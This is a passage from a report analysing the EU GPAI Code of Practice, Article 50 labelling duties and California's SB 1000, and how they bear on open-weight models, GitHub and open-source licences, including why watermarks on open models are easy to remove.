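If the developer of the open 7-billion-parameter model trains only on a public archive of web pages collected by someone else, it runs no crawler, and the two measures on web collection do not apply to it. The third draft would have required it to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the archive's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. The experts deleted that rule after criticism from all sides. The deletion helps open projects in particular, because many rely on shared datasets, but it does not make the data lawful, and authors can still sue under ordinary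 copyright law.

The developer must still reduce the chance that its model repeats protected text. One way is to remove duplicates from the training data, since models tend to memorise repeated passages. The developer cannot rely on a filter that blocks suspicious output, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without one. The Code requires only "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards, so the developer could argue that an open model does not need the filter, but the AI Office has not yet said so.

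Hugging Face's *EU AI Act: Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025) found the copyright rules promising but still too heavy for open developers. People use open models for many purposes and in many countries, which makes it hard to write one policy that complies with EU law everywhere. Hugging Face also regretted that the third draft no longer included explicit exemptions for small companies. The final chapter does not restore them, and its recitals state only that proportionate measures should take account of a provider's size. The instruction to assign responsibility leaves it unclear who in a loose group of volunteers would take it on, the same question GitHub and its allies asked about Parliament's draft.

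Open models with systemic risk must meet the same standards as closed ones, and the Code's third chapter, on safety and security, covers them. Hugging Face objected to the chapter's list of risks that every provider of such a model must assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. It thought only cyberattacks were concrete enough to measure, and that small teams without large safety departments would therefore be unable to prove their diligence. The experts kept all four risks. A lighter test for small teams would be hard to justify, because the danger depends on what a model can do and nobody can recall open weights after release.

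The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include developers of open models such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, but not EleutherAI, LAION or Hugging Face, which campaigned with GitHub in 2023.

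### GitHub's part in the Code

McKinley continued to discuss AI law in Europe after promising in September 2024 to work on the supporting texts. Renaissance Numérique's *"OFF-The-Record Meeting" with Shelley McKinley* (2024) announces a members-only session that the French think tank held with her in Paris that October, on subjects including the effect of AI legislation on platforms like GitHub.

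There is no readily available public record of GitHub commenting on the Code's drafts, joining a working group, meeting the AI Office or signing the OSI's letter. Its parent company, Microsoft, did have access to the Commission. LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* (2024), which draws on the EU's lobbying register, shows that the company spent between €7 million and €8 million on EU lobbying in the year to June 2024 and lists 221 high-level meetings with the Commission. Those totals do not show whether anyone raised GitHub's concerns about open source.

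Microsoft signed the Code, but GitHub is not listed separately, and it is unclear whether Microsoft's signature covers it. The Commission invites model providers to sign through someone with authority to bind them, and its public guidance does not address subsidiaries. Microsoft's commitments apply to a model that GitHub uses if Microsoft is the model's provider. If GitHub released a general-purpose model under its own name, it would be the provider and might need to sign for itself.

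The question matters little to most of GitHub's business. Hosting other people's models does not make GitHub their provider, and its coding assistant, Copilot, relies largely on models from other companies. In June 2026 GitHub publicly praised the EU's separate code of practice on AI-generated content.

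## The code on AI-generated content and GitHub's 2026 letter on California

The code that GitHub praised in June 2026 explains how to comply with Article 50 of the AI Act, which is meant to prevent deception. Without such rules, a caller might not realise they are talking to a machine, or a voter might mistake a synthetic video for a real one.

### What Article 50 requires

Providers of systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking duty does not cover tools that only help with standard editing or that leave the user's material substantially unchanged.

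The Act also places duties on deployers, its term for those who use an AI system in their work. The European Commission explains that they must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For plainly artistic, satirical or fictional works, Article 50, as reproduced on the Italian compliance site Certifico, requires only a notice that does not interfere with the work.

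| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic output in machine-readable form | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated text | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

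The December date comes from the amending law of July 2026. As Tech Policy Press noted before the law was adopted, the delay helps only providers already on the market in August. A provider that launched an image generator in September had to mark its output from the first day.

The exemption for open systems in Article 2(12) does not cover any of these duties, probably because the harm comes from the output. A fake recording of a politician misleads listeners just as much if the software that made it was open source. If the student in Porto turned the skills page into a chatbot that advises job seekers, the chatbot would have to tell visitors that they were talking to a machine, even if all its code was open.

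However, the marking duty applies only to AI systems, so it falls on whoever turns a bare image model into a product, not on the developer who published the model.

### Why open models are hard to mark

There are two common ways to mark an image. The provider can attach metadata, which is information about the file such as which system made it and when, and sign it digitally so that others can detect changes. The provider can also hide a watermark in the pixels.

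Both methods can fail even when a company runs the system on its own servers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis of the Californian bill that GitHub later criticised, notes that screenshots, compression and ordinary editing software can strip watermarks. People can also fake watermarks by passing a real photograph through an image generator, which returns it with a mark. WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people preserve video evidence, explains that even cropping an image with signed metadata breaks the link between the signature and the file. Editing programs can add a new signature that refers to the old one, but many do not.

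With a closed system, users have to strip the marks from each file. Once the weights are public, one person can remove the marking step and share the altered version, whose output will carry no marks. For example, the software released with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, in 2022 added its invisible watermark in a separate step, which users could skip by deleting a line of code.

Developers can make a watermark harder to remove by training the model so that the weights themselves produce it. This leaves no separate watermarking step to delete, but someone with the weights can still train the model further until the watermark weakens or disappears. The Act requires marking to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, which allows for such limits.

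### The code of practice

The Commission published the final Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts wrote the code, which went through two earlier drafts. Like the GPAI Code, it is voluntary but officially accepted as a way to show compliance.

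Under the code, providers should mark most content in at least two machine-readable ways. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes these as signed metadata and an invisible watermark. PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, adds that one is enough for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata.

Providers should also keep the marks on any material their systems process, and discourage users from removing them. PLMJ says providers can discourage removal through an acceptable use policy, terms and conditions, or other documentation that accompanies the system. Open-source developers can use accompanying documentation to warn users without changing the licence, which avoids the conflict that arose over acceptable use policies in the GPAI Code.

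The drafts dealt with open weights more directly. *EU AI Act: First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*, an article on the legal site JD Supra, reports that under the first draft, developers of open-weight models would build marking into the weights during training. This would have helped small companies that build products on these models, since they have to mark their output but may not know how to add a watermark. A summary on Mondaq also says that model developers would be expected to have marking in place before release.

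It is unclear whether GitHub helped draft the code. The process was open to providers of generative AI, developers of marking techniques, academics and civil society groups, among others, but GitHub praised the result without saying it had taken part. GitHub has not signed the code under its own name. The European Commission's (2026) list of 266 signatories, updated on 18 November, includes Microsoft but not GitHub.

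### The California rule and GitHub's letter

California passed its own law on AI-generated content, the California AI Transparency Act (SB 942), in 2024. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes a statement by the chairs of the working group on marking that the European rules were aligned with California's.

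The Californian law originally covered generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers had to embed hidden information in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool for detecting it. If a provider licensed its system to someone else, the contract had to require the licensee to keep the system's ability to embed this information. A provider who learned that a licensee had removed that ability had 96 hours to revoke the licence.

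SB 1000, a bill by State Senator Josh Becker, set out to correct the law before it took effect. The version of 9 June 2026 removed the threshold of a million users, so the law would cover anyone who produced a generative AI system that the public in California could use. It also rewrote the rule on licences:

- Every licence had to require that the system stay in compliance with the law, as far as technically feasible.
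- Every licence had to let the provider end the licensee's permission if a modification broke the law.
- A provider who knew that an identifiable licensee had made such a modification had to end the permission within 72 hours.
- The licensee then had to stop using or sharing the system, including modified copies.
- Providers did not have to monitor their licensees.

In its analysis of 16 June, the Assembly committee said these changes make the rule compatible with common licensing practices. It recorded no opposition to the bill, although TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that model developers would have to police other people's compliance.

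A week later, on 23 June, GitHub announced that it had joined Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla Corporation in a letter asking for amendments. It argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, and that developers can build on each other's work only because nobody can later withdraw permission. A duty to revoke would therefore, it said, conflict with widely used licences and create uncertainty for every downstream project. GitHub also thought the duty unnecessary, because the law already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy a system.

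GitHub pointed to the EU's "AI Act Transparency Code of Practice" as an alternative, saying that the code considers it sufficient to notify downstream users of best practices in documentation. The GPAI Code also has a transparency chapter, but GitHub almost certainly meant the code on AI-generated content, which covers the same subject as the Californian law and had appeared thirteen days earlier.

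GitHub's description of the code on AI-generated content is only partly right. Documentation is enough to meet the measure on discouraging the removal of marks, and the code does not require developers to revoke anyone's licence. But a provider that signs the code must still mark its output, usually in two ways, and cannot replace the marks with a notice. The comparison with California was fair on the narrow question of what a developer must do when someone else removes the marks.

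### The Software Freedom Conservancy's objection

The strongest public reply came from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects and has long urged developers to leave GitHub. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) accused the coalition of misrepresenting how free-software licences work. He made three main arguments.

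The first was that the dispute was irrelevant because none of the widely used generative AI systems is free software. People use them through a thin interface, while the systems themselves run as secret code on company servers. Kühn noted that GitHub had not named any system that the rule would affect.

He agreed that permissive licences such as MIT, which place few conditions on users, are irrevocable. But he said they let anyone who passes on the software add further terms, so a company could release a model under the MIT licence with an extra term that satisfied California.

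His last argument concerned the GPL, a family of licences that require people who share modified versions of a program to do so on the same terms. The GPL ends automatically for anyone who violates it, so free software already has licences that terminate. It also requires anyone who cannot satisfy both the licence and a conflicting outside obligation to stop distributing the program.

A commenter replying to the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) on social media thought this missed the problem. Every open-source licence permits modification, so a user who removes a watermark has not broken the licence, and a developer who terminated it anyway would be in breach. The commenter added that the June version of SB 1000 avoided this only by requiring new restrictions that no open-source licence may contain.

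### Testing both sides against the bill

The commenter was right about the June text. Kühn showed that developers could comply with the bill, but not that they could still offer open source if they did. A term that forbids removing the marking function restricts modification, which the Open Source Definition requires licences to allow, so the MIT licence with that term added would no longer be an open-source licence. The GPL's automatic termination does not help, because it applies to people who break the GPL, and removing a watermark does not break it. The clause on conflicting obligations resolves the conflict by stopping distribution, which GitHub's coalition wanted to avoid.

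Kühn's point about secret systems was stronger under the original law, which applied only to services with more than a million users. The bill has no such threshold, so it could also cover small image and audio models that anyone can download. Black Forest Labs, which signed the letter, has published image models under Apache 2.0, which grants an expressly irrevocable copyright licence. Kühn might not call these models free software without their training data, but the conflict with the licence exists either way.

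GitHub overstated the problem of licence revocation. The June bill required revocation only when a provider knew that an identifiable licensee had broken the rules, and developers of downloadable models seldom know who their users are. The compulsory licence terms were a bigger problem because they would have applied to every release from the start.

Its claim that the law already covered downstream developers was also incomplete. Someone who modifies a model and offers it to the public in California would be a provider under the bill, but someone who removes the marking, runs the model privately and posts only the images would not, because the public can't use that system. WITNESS had such gaps in mind when it wrote to Becker on 17 August. It called termination the only way to stop licensees who drop the disclosures, endorsed the Conservancy's analysis and asked legislators to keep the provision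 as drafted.

### What became of SB 1000

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), no longer specifies what providers must put in their licences. Instead, providers must notify licensees of their legal obligations when they grant the licence. A provider who learns that an identifiable licensee has made a system non-compliant must now, within 72 hours, either end the permission or send the licensee a notice.

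A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee refuses or does not report back, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. Providers still have no duty to monitor anyone. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the change as replacing revocation with notice, remediation and reporting.

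The amendment gives GitHub most of what it asked for. A developer can keep an Apache or GPL licence unchanged, because the law itself now orders licensees to repair the system or stop using it. It also addresses WITNESS's concern better than revocation did, since licensees face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. The rule is still stricter than the EU code, which does not make developers report users to the authorities. GitHub's letter probably helped, because the amendment followed it by only a few months and dealt with its central complaint, but TechNet had raised a related concern earlier. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) does not mention open source, but it lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the measures Newsom signed. That ban targets the people who remove marks rather than the developers.

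The enacted law also requires hidden disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. No known method achieves this for open models once users have the weights. A court could read the feasibility clause as excusing open models, or it could expect developers to use the most durable watermark available, even if a determined user can remove it.

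GitHub also faces a rule that its June post did not mention. From 1 January 2027, sites that offer the source code or weights of generative AI systems for download may not knowingly make available a system that fails to add the required disclosures. The original law would have limited the rule to systems with more than a million users, but SB 1000 extended it to small projects. The word "knowingly" protects a host that is unaware of a problem, but the law does not explain what a host must do after someone reports a model on its site.
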